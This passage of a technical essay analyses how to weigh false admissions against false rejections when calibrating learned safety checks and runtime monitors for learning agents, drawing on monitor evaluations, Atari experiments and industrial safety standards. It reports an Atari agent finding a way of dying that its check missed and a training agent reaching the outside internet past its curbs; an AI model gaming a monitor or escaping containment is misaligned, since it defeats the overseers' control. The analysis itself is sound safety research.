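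If the scores are wrong but still rank actions correctly, the designer can compensate by choosing the threshold from data. Flores and colleagues note that finding the best threshold for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. A single threshold can't correct errors that vary with the situation, such as when a check underestimates danger at high speed and overestimates it at low speed.

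A common cause of bad calibration is training data with a different share of unsafe actions. Elkan derives the correction. If p is correct when a share b of the actions is unsafe, and the share changes to b′, the new probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Suppose a designer trains a check on equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions and then uses it where u is 1 percent. A score of 50 percent then corresponds to a true probability of 1 percent, so if a false admission counts 99 times as much as a false rejection, the right threshold on the raw score is 50 percent. If the designer set it at 1 percent, the check would reject actions with a true risk as low as about one in 9,800. The formula assumes that only the proportions of safe and unsafe actions have changed, and that the actions within each group look the same as before. An agent that is still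 learning may well break that assumption.

### When a lower false admission rate is worth the price

Take two checks at u = 1 percent. Check X has A = 10 percent and R = 1 percent, and check Y has A = 1 percent and R = 10 percent. In 100,000 proposals they make these errors:

| | False admissions | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Check X | 100 | 990 |
| Check Y | 10 | 9,900 |

Replacing X with Y prevents 90 false admissions and adds 8,910 false rejections, which is 99 for each one prevented. Y is therefore better only if a false admission costs more than 99 times as much as a false rejection. In general, the two checks cost the same when

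c_A/c_R = ((1 − u)/u) × (R_Y − R_X)/(A_X − A_Y).

X and Y are mirror images, so the last fraction is 1 and the break-even ratio is the number of safe proposals per unsafe one. The ratio would be 9 if u were 10 percent and 999 if u were 0.1 percent.

The comparison should also include two trivial checks, one that admits everything and one that rejects everything. The same formula shows which of the four checks has the lowest score at u = 1 percent.

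| Cost of a false admission, in false rejections | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.1 | Admit everything |
| 1.1 to 99 | Check X |
| 99 to 8,910 | Check Y |
| Above 8,910 | Reject everything |

A designer who can't say whether a fall is as bad as 200 false rejections or 5,000 can still choose Y, because both values lie in the same range. Provost and Fawcett recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis because people seldom know the costs exactly. If a designer sets c_A at a million to be safe, the option with the lowest total cost is to stop the agent from doing anything, as the last row shows.

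### The curve over all thresholds

X and Y could be the same model with two different thresholds. Raising the threshold on a danger score lowers R and raises A, and plotting A against R for every threshold gives a curve. At one end the check admits everything (R = 0, A = 100 percent), and at the other it rejects everything (R = 100 percent, A = 0). Most researchers instead plot 1 − A, the share of unsafe actions caught, against R and call the result the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. One check is better than another however the two errors are weighted only if its curve is at least as good at every value of R.

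One method's curve is seldom the best throughout. Provost and Fawcett describe tests on ten public datasets, where this happened on only one of them. In an earlier study of six medical datasets, which they also discuss, it happened on none.

Many researchers report a single number, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe action gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. It averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that nobody would use in a safety application.

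An example adapted from Provost and Fawcett shows how combining the two errors into one score can go wrong. Check V recognises half of the unsafe actions with certainty and scores all other actions at random. Check W recognises 40 percent of the safe actions with certainty and scores all other actions at random.

| | Check V | Check W |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| R when A is 50 percent | 0% | 30% |
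| R when A is 10 percent | 80% | 54% |
| R when A is 1 percent | 98% | 59% |

V has the larger area, but W rejects far fewer safe actions at any A below about 29 percent. V's advantage comes from thresholds that admit a third or more of the unsafe actions.

Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data on breast cancer. Doctors prescribe a preventive drug when a woman's estimated risk is above a threshold, which different guidelines set between 1.66 and 3 percent. One of the four models they compared was tuned for a threshold of 2 percent. Its area was 0.591, against 0.606 for the best of the others. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was also the worst, at 0.0415 against 0.0263. They then moved every prediction below 1.66 percent up to 1.66 and every prediction above 3 percent down to 3, so that only differences between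 those limits counted. On this measure the tuned model had the lowest error, about 18 percent below the rest.

Statisticians disagree about how serious the problem with the area is. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) calls the area incoherent when each decision depends only on a score and a threshold. According to Flores and colleagues, the objection is that the area averages over different assumptions about how bad one error is relative to the other, and weights those assumptions by the model's own scores, so the weights differ between models. The H measure uses the same fixed weights for every model. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that defenders of the area consider those fixed weights unnatural and show that the area is consistent under slightly different assumptions.

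According to Flores and colleagues, the area under the curve is an appropriate measure when a quota links the decisions and its size is unknown or varies. For example, a human overseer might be able to review only the riskiest few actions each hour. A check that judges every action on its own has no quota, so it is better to measure only the useful part of the curve. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) does this by limiting both error rates, and it shows that including the area outside those limits can reverse a comparison.

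### Capping false admissions instead of pricing them

Some designers are unwilling to put a price on a fall. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) gives medical screening as an example of the difficulty, since nobody can say exactly what anxiety or pain costs. The alternative is to set a limit α and

minimise R subject to A ≤ α.

This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the two statisticians who developed it for hypothesis testing. According to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), researchers began to use it for classification only this century.

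With a cap of 10 percent, both checks satisfy the cap, and X is better because it rejects fewer safe actions. With a cap of 1 percent, only Y satisfies it. For a cap of 5 percent, Provost and Fawcett's method chooses between the checks at random for each proposal. Choosing X with probability 4/9 and Y otherwise gives A = 5 percent and R = 6 percent, which meets the cap and rejects fewer safe actions than Y alone.

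A cap still implies a price. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives the rule that minimises expected cost in terms of a likelihood ratio, which is how common a given state and action are among unsafe proposals divided by how common they are among safe ones. Applied to a safety check, the rule is to reject when

likelihood ratio > (c_R/c_A) × (1 − u)/u.

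The best rule under a cap has the same form, as *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) explains, except that the cap determines the cutoff. If k is the cutoff at which A just equals α, the cap implies that

c_A/c_R = (1 − u)/(u·k).

If k is 0.25 and u is 1 percent, the implied ratio is 396, so tightening the cap slightly would add 396 false rejections for each false admission it prevented. A designer should loosen the cap if they find that excessive, and tighten it if they think a fall is as bad as 5,000 false rejections.

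A fixed cap and a fixed cost ratio stop being equivalent when the agent becomes safer. If u falls to 0.1 percent and nothing else changes, the same cap implies a cost ratio of 3,996. Comparing a cap of 1 percent with a cost ratio of 500 shows how the choice between them affects the errors.

| Per 100,000 proposals | Cap of 1 percent | Cost ratio of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1 percent | Y: 10 false admissions, 9,900 false rejections | Y: 10 false admissions, 9,900 false rejections |
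| u = 0.1 percent | Y: 1 false admission, 9,990 false rejections | X: 10 false admissions, 999 false rejections |

With the cap, the agent's progress reduces false admissions and leaves false rejections unchanged, while with the fixed ratio it does the opposite.

The cap also has to apply to the true rate, which nobody knows exactly. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that if a designer tunes A to equal the cap on a sample, the true rate has a considerable chance of exceeding it. To meet the cap reliably, the designer needs a safety margin that depends on the amount of data.

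### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Neither a total cost nor a cap shows how much a check improves on having no check at all. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that do. Their monitors judge the output of a perception model, such as a pedestrian detector, instead of an agent's action, but the arithmetic is the same. Let S be the total safety reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, and M the total reward for progress on the task. Then, averaged over all situations,

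- Safety Gain = S with the monitor − S without it;
- Residual Hazard = S with a perfect model − S with the monitor;
- Availability Cost = M without the monitor − M with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor.

In the simplest case, every accepted error reduces safety by one unit and every false rejection reduces progress by one unit. If u is the share of outputs that are wrong, Safety Gain is u(1 − A), Residual Hazard is uA and Availability Cost is (1 − u)R. For the check in the running example, these three values would be 0.0098, 0.0002 and 0.099. The expected loss is c_A times the Residual Hazard plus c_R times the Availability Cost.

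Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used this simple version for a neural network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, and the network made an error on about a fifth of them. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted approach. Another checked for unusual images using properties such as brightness, and a third checked for unusual patterns inside the network. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

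| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Aircraft position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 77% | 20% |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80% | 19% |
| Network patterns | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 52% | 39% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 39 percent of the images that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, and the expected-cost formula supports this conclusion. Rejecting every image would give a Residual Hazard of zero and an Availability Cost of 0.798. This has a lower expected cost than any monitor or combination they tested when an accepted error is weighted more than about 4.7 times as heavily as a false rejection,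 and the ratio is surely higher for a landing aircraft.

All three measures depend on u, which makes them hard to compare between conditions. Dario and colleagues also tested deliberately damaged images. With the heaviest noise, the monitor for unusual images had a Safety Gain of 0.816 and an Availability Cost of 0.184. The two figures add up to 1 because the monitor rejected every image. The Availability Cost was still low because the network got few of these images right, so rejecting them all lost few correct answers.

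### Weighting errors by severity

So far every false admission has counted equally, but some failures are much worse than others. Guerin and colleagues point out that a car does far more harm by mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30 than by mistaking a speed limit of 30 for a limit of 20.

One way to include severity is to let the costs, and with them the threshold, vary from one decision to the next. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of x. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance. The bank should then refuse a payment if the probability of fraud is at least

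(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

This threshold is about 40 percent for a $10 payment and 4 percent for a $1,000 payment. Similarly, the cart's check could use a lower threshold at high speed, where a fall does more damage.

The error rate itself can also account for severity. Provost and Fawcett suggest weighting each case by the damage it would cause. Suppose that, of the 1,000 unsafe proposals in the running example, 990 would each cause 10 units of damage and the other 10 would each cause 10,000. If all 20 false admissions are minor, the check has let through 0.2 percent of the total possible damage. If two of them are severe, it has let through 18 percent. A is 2 percent in both cases. The weighted rate describes the danger better, but it depends heavily on a handful of events, so it is much less certain.

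### Why fixed costs fit exploration poorly

The expected-cost formula assumes that errors add up independently, so the hundredth false rejection counts as much as the first and has no effect on anything else. Two simulations by Guerin and colleagues show how inaccurate this assumption can be, even without learning.

In the first, a car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars, while a monitor checked the camera images for faults. Scored image by image, the monitor did well, with an Availability Cost of 0.065. But each alarm stopped the car for the rest of the episode, so an early false alarm eliminated all the progress it would otherwise have made. Measured over whole episodes, the Availability Cost was 0.800, and the monitor prevented only half of the accidents.

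In the other simulation, a drone chose a place for an emergency landing. If the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone opened a parachute and came down wherever it was. Rejecting a good landing site could therefore make the outcome more dangerous, and in some cases the Safety Gain was negative. A c_R based only on lost time would leave out this danger from false rejections.

Measures that add up rewards to the end of the episode, like those of Guerin and colleagues, can capture these effects on later states. But they assume a fixed policy, and during exploration a rejection can change the policy too. Suppose the check wrongly stops the cart from accelerating on a long, empty stretch. One such rejection delays the cart by a minute. But if the check stops it every time, the agent never receives the reward for driving fast and may learn a slow policy, which loses a minute on every later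 delivery. Once the agent has learned to drive fast, the same rejection causes little loss beyond the one-minute delay.

The harm from a false admission can change in a similar way, since the agent or the check may learn something from an early fall that prevents later ones. Measuring the full effect of a single verdict would require comparing two whole training runs that differ only in that verdict. Assigning a fixed weight to each error is therefore most realistic late in training, when the policy has almost stopped changing, and least realistic at the start, when the agent has the most to learn from the actions the check rejects.

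## Why admitting unsafe actions usually counts for more

In the running example, a false admission counts 99 times as much as a false rejection, because a fall delays the cart by 100 minutes and braking delays it by one. The usual reasons for such a weighting are harm that is permanent or falls on other people, the length of training, and the reward an agent may collect for an unsafe action. Lost time is seldom the main reason. The weight these considerations justify varies greatly between training runs.

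### Permanent harm and harm to others

If the check wrongly stops the cart from speeding up, the agent can usually propose the same action on its next trip, but if the cart falls on someone, no later decision can undo the harm. Saunders and colleagues make this distinction for a car learning to drive. Driving slowly is tolerable while it learns, but hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, and the car has to avoid it from the start.

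It also matters who bears the harm. The cart's owner profits from fast deliveries and may accept some broken parcels, but a person walking below the platform gains nothing and has not agreed to the risk. The harm need not be physical. Saunders and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which repeated thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down. Unsafe exploration can also disrupt the developer's own work. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached the outside internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This incident was a containment failure rather than a measured error of a learned check.

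Many violations do far less damage. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the Atari games in their experiments contain no real catastrophes, since researchers don't mind if an agent dies millions of times while learning a game. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 "catastrophes" in each of the three games without harming anyone. For a check with the same A and R, false admissions might deserve a small weight in a simulator and a very large one on a street.

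The agent cannot always replace a rejected action. Saunders and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a deep reinforcement-learning agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges in the game Montezuma's Revenge. If a check wrongly rejects the jump into a rarely visited room, the agent may need millions of frames to get another chance. A standing prohibition can also remove a useful strategy permanently. In Space Invaders, the researchers prohibited the agent from shooting its own defensive barriers, although a player can shoot a slit through them and attack from behind it. Their agent did not appear to use this trick, so the prohibition did no harm, but it might have limited a better agent.

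### Small error rates over long training

With u at 1 percent and A at 2 percent, the check makes one false admission in every 5,000 proposals on average. If the errors are independent and each proposal takes one step, the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.02)^10,000 ≈ 86 percent.

A designer can also start from an acceptable chance, δ, and work backwards to the false admission rate. Setting 1 − (1 − uA)^T equal to δ and solving for A gives

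A = (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)) / u ≈ δ / (uT),

where the approximation holds when δ is small. For a 1 percent chance over a million steps,

A ≈ 0.01 / (0.01 × 1,000,000) = 0.000001,

or one unsafe proposal admitted in a million. That is 20,000 times lower than the rate in the running example.

| Steps | Chance of at least one false admission if A = 2 percent | A needed for a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
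| 1,000 | 18 percent | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 86 percent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | almost certain | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | almost certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These figures change if errors at different steps depend on one another. Suppose that one in ten trained checks has an A of 20 percent and the other nine make no false admissions. The average A is still 2 percent, and the average number of false admissions in 10,000 steps is still two. But the chance that a given run contains any is now about 10 percent instead of 86, because a run with the flawed check has about 20 and the rest have none.

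Errors within a run can also cluster. If false admissions come in bursts of ten, an A of one in 100,000 is enough to keep the chance of any burst in a million steps at about 1 percent. Clustering helps when the designer's main concern is avoiding even one failure, but it doesn't reduce the total damage if every failure in a burst does the same harm.

The stricter target of one in a million works with any pattern of dependence, because the chance of at least one false admission cannot exceed the expected number, uAT. But this bound uses the average of uA over the whole run, which may differ from a value measured early on. For example, an agent that learns to exploit its check makes both unsafe proposals and false admissions more common.

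False rejections also accumulate. With R at 10 percent, a million steps contain about 99,000 of them. If finding a fast route requires the agent to take 20 particular safe actions in a row, and the errors are independent, the check allows the whole sequence only 12 percent of the time (0.9^20).

A longer run alone therefore does not make a false admission worse relative to a false rejection. If someone can put the cart back on the platform after 100 minutes, doubling the length of training doubles the expected loss from both kinds of error, and the right weight stays at 99. The argument from accumulation holds only if even one failure is unacceptable or ends the run. If a fall destroys the only cart, a fall at step 5,000 of a million also prevents the remaining 995,000 steps.

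### Rewarded mistakes

An agent learns to repeat actions that earn reward, and an unsafe action may earn a lot of it before causing a failure. The cart that speeds up with 20 free cells ahead moves quickly for several steps before it goes over the edge. If the reward for speed exceeds the penalty for falling, the agent will propose this acceleration more often, so more of its proposals will be unsafe actions of the kind that the check wrongly admits.

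An agent can sometimes earn more reward by failing. Saunders and colleagues treated any death on the first level of the Atari game Road Runner as a catastrophe. An agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of that level, where it scored more points than on the second, and it eventually found a way of dying that the check did not detect.

However, an observed failure provides information that a rejection doesn't. After the check failed in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues reviewed its 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The deaths alerted them to a problem, but the mistakes were in the old labels, so a careful review could have found them before any deaths occurred.

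A check can also learn about danger without admitting unsafe actions, if a person can recognise those actions when they are proposed. The Pong check learned from about 120 labeled catastrophes, all of them attempts that the human overseer had blocked. Admitted failures are most informative when nobody can tell beforehand that an action is unsafe.

The agent may not remember the lesson. Saunders and colleagues trained another Pong agent with a large penalty for each catastrophe but no check to block its actions. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate seemed to level off above zero. To find out why, they counted how often an agent with a check attempted catastrophic actions after long training. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled actions from its policy or always took the most probable one.

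| | Random choice from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off | 0.003 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but switching off the randomness while the agent kept learning did not. The researchers concluded that the network was forgetting how bad the action was as it learned other things. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. One catastrophe may therefore not be enough to prevent the next, at least for agents like this one from 2017. Algorithms that store examples of past failures, such as intrinsic fear, are designed to reduce this problem.

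### When rejecting is dangerous

These arguments support a larger weight on false admissions, but not an unlimited one. If a check rejects everything, A = 0, but the agent can't learn the task because it sees only what the fallback does. Saunders and colleagues avoid this by starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false rejections, and raising it until the agent can learn. Less extreme caution also has a downside, which experiments with conservative safety critics have measured.

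A very large weight also assumes that the fallback is safe. Suppose that the delays are the same as before, but braking itself causes a fall with probability f, perhaps because another cart is following closely. If admitting the action leads to a fall with probability p, the expected loss is 100p minutes for admitting and 1 + 100f for rejecting. The check should reject when

p ≥ 0.01 + f.

With safe brakes, the threshold is 1 percent. If f is 2 percent, the threshold rises to 3 percent. A worse fall would shrink the 0.01 towards zero, but with f at 2 percent the threshold would never drop below 2 percent, because rejecting an action that is safer than the fallback only adds danger.

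The drone in the previous section opens a parachute if its monitor rejects every landing site, which is a dangerous fallback. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested such a system in more detail, without any learning during the flight. In their scenario, a drone about 50 metres above a city develops a fault and has to come down. A neural network labels parts of the camera image as categories such as road, building or tree, and the system ranks possible landing areas by how hazardous they look. A monitor then checks the areas in order, starting with the best, until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute, possibly above a busy road.

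The basic monitor rechecked each candidate landing place at higher resolution. A stricter version also rejected areas where the network's output left it uncertain whether something unsafe was present. The researchers tested both on 70 images, first unaltered and then with simulated disturbances. The safety gain below is how much the monitor lowered the average hazard of the chosen landing place, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the basic monitor's result first and the stricter one's second.

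| Images | A | R | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18.4%, 10.4% | 10.5%, 18.7% | 0.144, 0.122 |
| Altered brightness | 13.7%, 7.0% | 16.5%, 25.1% | 0.144, 0.164 |
| Fog | 34.3%, 21.7% | 20.0%, 30.2% | 0.099, 0.091 |
| Motion blur | 5.9%, 3.4% | 50.5%, 53.7% | 0.026, 0.016 |
| Shifted pixels | 30.5%, 19.2% | 14.1%, 25.4% | 0.134, 0.053 |
| Pixel trap | 14.2%, 9.7% | 17.0%, 26.3% | 0.087, 0.055 |

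The stricter monitor admitted fewer unsafe areas in every row, yet in all but one row the drone ended up somewhere more hazardous on average. Each false rejection pushes the drone towards a lower-ranked area or the parachute. On unaltered images, the system's first choice had a hazard 0.502 lower than the parachute drop, so rejecting every candidate could greatly increase the hazard. Some of the differences are small, and all six rows use versions of the same 70 images, so the pattern is weaker evidence than six separate tests would be. Still, a designer who looked only at A would have chosen the stricter monitor in all six rows.

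Guerin and colleagues note that choosing slowly is also dangerous, because a longer search can increase the risk of a collision or a power failure. Processing a full-resolution image took about a minute, which was too slow for an emergency, so they shrank the image and used the full resolution only around the candidates. Another version of the monitor ran the network ten times on each candidate to estimate its uncertainty. On unaltered images, its safety gain was 0.148, against 0.144 for the basic monitor, but it needed 34.5 seconds per image instead of 2.1. The safety gain doesn't include the danger of those extra 32 seconds in the air, so this version may well be the worse choice despite its higher score.

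### Missed demands and spurious trips in industry

Engineers who design protection systems for process plants face the same two errors. Such a system might close a pipeline when the pressure is too high. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish failing to act on a demand, such as excess pressure, from acting without one, which engineers call a spurious trip. The first error corresponds to a false admission and the second to a false rejection.

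The general safety standard, IEC 61508, classifies spurious trips as "safe failures" because they put the equipment into a safe state. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains, though, that IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function. Ye adds that safety engineers often overlook this requirement because they are preoccupied with missed demands.

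Lost production is only one reason for the limit. Ye warns that operators lose trust in a function that trips too often and may bypass it, temporarily or for good. Each restart also gives people a chance to make a mistake. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) adds two more reasons: stress on components and hazards while the system is being restored. Some trips are dangerous in themselves, such as an airbag inflating while the car is moving.

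The risk of a bypass can reverse a comparison between two checks. In the previous section, check X had an A of 10 percent and an R of 1 percent, and check Y had the reverse. Suppose that Y's constant interruptions lead people to switch it off for a tenth of the proposals, while X stays on. Y's effective false admission rate is then

0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 100 percent = 10.9 percent,

which is higher than X's. Someone who measured Y only while it was switched on would still report 1 percent.

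Redundancy shows the conflict between the two errors most directly. With two valves in a row on a pipeline, either one can stop the flow, so the system fails to stop it when needed only if both valves fail. But either valve can also close by mistake and interrupt production. Lundteigen and Rausand conclude that a safer design of this kind is more prone to spurious trips. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* mentions a similar side effect of fail-safe design and recommends calculating the spurious activation rate as part of the design.

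The same arithmetic applies to several learned checks that vote on each action. In the table, each check has an assumed A of 2 percent and R of 10 percent. Their errors are independent in the middle columns. In the last two columns, all the checks share a tenth of their errors, a simple version of what engineers call common-cause failure.

| Reject the action if | A, independent | R, independent | A, some shared errors | R, some shared errors |
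|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only check rejects it | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Either of two rejects it | 0.04% | 19% | 0.23% | 18% |
| Both of two reject it | 4.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| At least two of three reject it | 0.12% | 2.8% | 0.30% | 3.3% |

With two checks, designers have to choose which error to reduce. A majority vote of three reduces both, but shared errors remove much of the benefit, and checks trained on the same data probably share more than a tenth of their mistakes. The shared portion can also differ between false rejections and false admissions. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck actuator, which can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

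The comparison with industry is limited because a plant that restarts after a spurious trip returns to a process its engineers already understand, whereas an agent may still be learning its task. A false rejection can therefore also deprive the agent of experience it needs.

### Finite weights and absolute prohibitions

Any finite weight on false admissions, however large, allows them to be traded against false rejections, just as valuing a collision at a million lost minutes allows safety to be traded against time. If one false admission counts as much as 5,000 false rejections, the designer should accept one more false admission to prevent 5,001 false rejections. An absolute prohibition, such as a rule that an agent must never hit a pedestrian, rules out such trades.

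An absolute prohibition is hard to apply to a learned check because the check outputs probabilities. As the weight on false admissions grows without limit, the formula's rejection threshold falls to zero, and the check has to reject every action with any chance of being unsafe. A neural network almost never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so it would reject practically every action. To let the agent act at all, someone has to decide what probability of being unsafe is acceptable.

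Saunders and colleagues prohibit catastrophic actions absolutely and aim for a check that never misses one. Yet each time they raise the threshold to let the agent learn, they may let through a catastrophe that the stricter check would have stopped. Because of the prohibition, they still prioritize avoiding false admissions and consider false rejections only when these prevent learning, but they can no longer guarantee that the agent will never take a prohibited action.

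Guerin and colleagues use both approaches for the drone. The system excludes any landing area that appears to contain a road, a car or a building. It ranks the remaining areas partly by finite hazard scores: 3 for trees, 2 for unidentified background, 1 for people and 0 for low vegetation. Trees score higher than people because they may hide something underneath, and because the researchers assume that the drone comes down by parachute. When the researchers evaluate the results, they give even the excluded kinds of area a finite score. A landing place with any road in it counts as 1 and one covered entirely by trees counts as 0.5, so in the average, one landing on a road counts the same as two entirely in trees.

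Better data could settle some of this, such as how often drones that land in trees injure someone, or how often the cart's false admissions end in a fall. But no measurement can determine how many late parcels are worth one injury, or whether the cart's owner may expose passers-by to a risk for faster delivery. Two people who agree on u, A, R and the damage from every kind of failure can still choose different thresholds, especially if one owns the cart and the other walks under the platform every day. Guerin and colleagues say that their hazard scores reflect their own understanding of the problem and that other applications might need different values.

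## Limiting unsafe admissions and counting the safe actions lost

A designer who caps the false admission rate, as in the Neyman–Pearson approach, must still find a threshold that meets the cap, usually with few unsafe examples. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from a modest number of unsafe examples, without assumptions about the check's accuracy. A badly trained check can meet the same cap as a good one, but it will usually reject more safe actions.

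### Setting the threshold from unsafe examples

Mootz and colleagues calibrated their checks in five steps:

1. Train the check, then stop changing it.
2. Collect n unsafe actions that played no part in the training, and compute the risk score of each.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose δ, the highest acceptable chance of admitting an unsafe action, and calculate k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
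5. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold τ, so that the check rejects every action with a score of τ or more.

With 598 unsafe actions and a chosen δ of 0.02, 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, which rounds down to k = 11. The threshold is therefore the eleventh-lowest score.

This works because a new unsafe action from the same source, ranked by score with the 598 calibration actions, is equally likely to land in any of the 599 places. The check admits it only if it scores below the eleventh-lowest calibration score, which puts it in one of the lowest eleven places. The chance of that is 11/599, or 1.84 percent. With k = 12, it would be 12/599, or 2.003 percent, just over the limit.

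The method needs k to be at least 1, so n must be at least 1/δ − 1. A cap of 2 percent therefore requires at least 49 unsafe actions, and the one-in-a-million rate needed for the million-step run in the previous section requires at least 999,999.

With fewer examples, the check can keep the guarantee only by rejecting more or less blindly. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove this for any rule that uses only the order of the scores and has to work for every distribution of them. For such a rule,

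R ≥ 1 − (n + 1)δ.

With 24 unsafe examples and a cap of 2 percent, the check has to reject at least half of the safe actions. At the minimum of 49 examples, this lower bound on rejections disappears, but the threshold is then the lowest score, so one odd example can make the check very strict. Luo and colleagues suggest using about one and a half times the minimum, or roughly 30 unsafe examples for a cap of 5 percent. They applied the method to a system that warns drivers of danger, and in many of their tests the system gave false alarms in less than 1 percent of safe situations.

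### What the 2 percent is an average over

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive actions from one episode generally aren't, because they resemble each other. Mootz and colleagues therefore used only one unsafe action from each calibration episode, and 598 of the 600 episodes contained at least one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) did much the same for a robot task in which the failure was a spill, using only the action sequence that caused the spill in each failed run.

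This choice gives an episode with thirty unsafe actions the same weight as an episode with one, so the cap limits A averaged over episodes. If the check does worst in the episodes with the most unsafe actions, the share of all unsafe actions that it admits can be higher than that average.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. A different set of 598 unsafe actions would have given a different threshold and a different true A. If the actions are independent, the true A averages 1.84 percent over all possible calibration sets but exceeds 2 percent for about 35 percent of them. A designer who wants to be 95 percent sure that this particular check meets the cap has to use a lower threshold. With 598 actions, that threshold is the seventh-lowest score instead of the eleventh-lowest, which lowers the average A to 1.17 percent.

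Luo and colleagues explain whom the weaker guarantee suits. A driver rarely faces more than one imminent collision, so what matters is a low chance of a missed warning each time. A company with a large fleet also has to worry that many misses might happen together, which the guarantee doesn't rule out. An agent in training is more like the fleet, because it may propose thousands of unsafe actions to the same check. If an unlucky calibration set produced a poor threshold, the check applies that threshold to every one of those actions.

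### When a test finds no false admissions

Suppose a designer has already fixed the check and tests it on n independent unsafe actions, and it rejects them all. This doesn't prove that A is zero. A check with an A of 5 percent would still catch 30 out of 30 about 21 percent of the time. In general the chance of no admissions is (1 − A)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper limit

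A = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 clean trials the limit is 9.5 percent, and after 1,000 it is 0.3 percent. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

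To show that A is below 2 percent in such a test, the check must reject 149 unsafe actions without a miss. If 1 percent of proposed actions are unsafe, the agent has to propose about 14,900 actions to produce that many. A check with an A of 1 percent, half the limit, would pass only 22 percent of the time.

The limit is also too optimistic if someone tests many candidates and keeps one that happened not to fail. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, correct for this when they screen exploratory manoeuvres for a simulated racing car. The track's friction is uncertain, and some manoeuvres would help the program estimate it. Before each decision, the program tests up to 64 candidate plans in 1,000 simulated runs each, with random friction and disturbances. It admits a plan only if the upper limit on its failure probability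 is within a set tolerance. To keep the chance of any wrong limit at 5 percent, they divide that 5 percent among the 64 tests. Zero failures in 1,000 runs then give a limit of 0.713 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

They also varied the tolerance on a very slippery track and drove the selected manoeuvre for eight seconds.

| Tolerance | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Upper limit | What happened on the track |
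|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.713% | no violation |
| 5% | 22 | 4.081% | tyres exceeded their force limit |
| 10% | 66 | 9.447% | tyres exceeded their force limit |

One drive per tolerance is too few to show whether the limits were right. The simulations drew friction values evenly from 0.45 to 0.58, the range the program still considered possible, but the real friction was 0.45, the bottom of that range. The true risk on this track may therefore have been well above the average risk to which the limit applies. The limit also covers only one decision, so the risks of successive manoeuvres add up.

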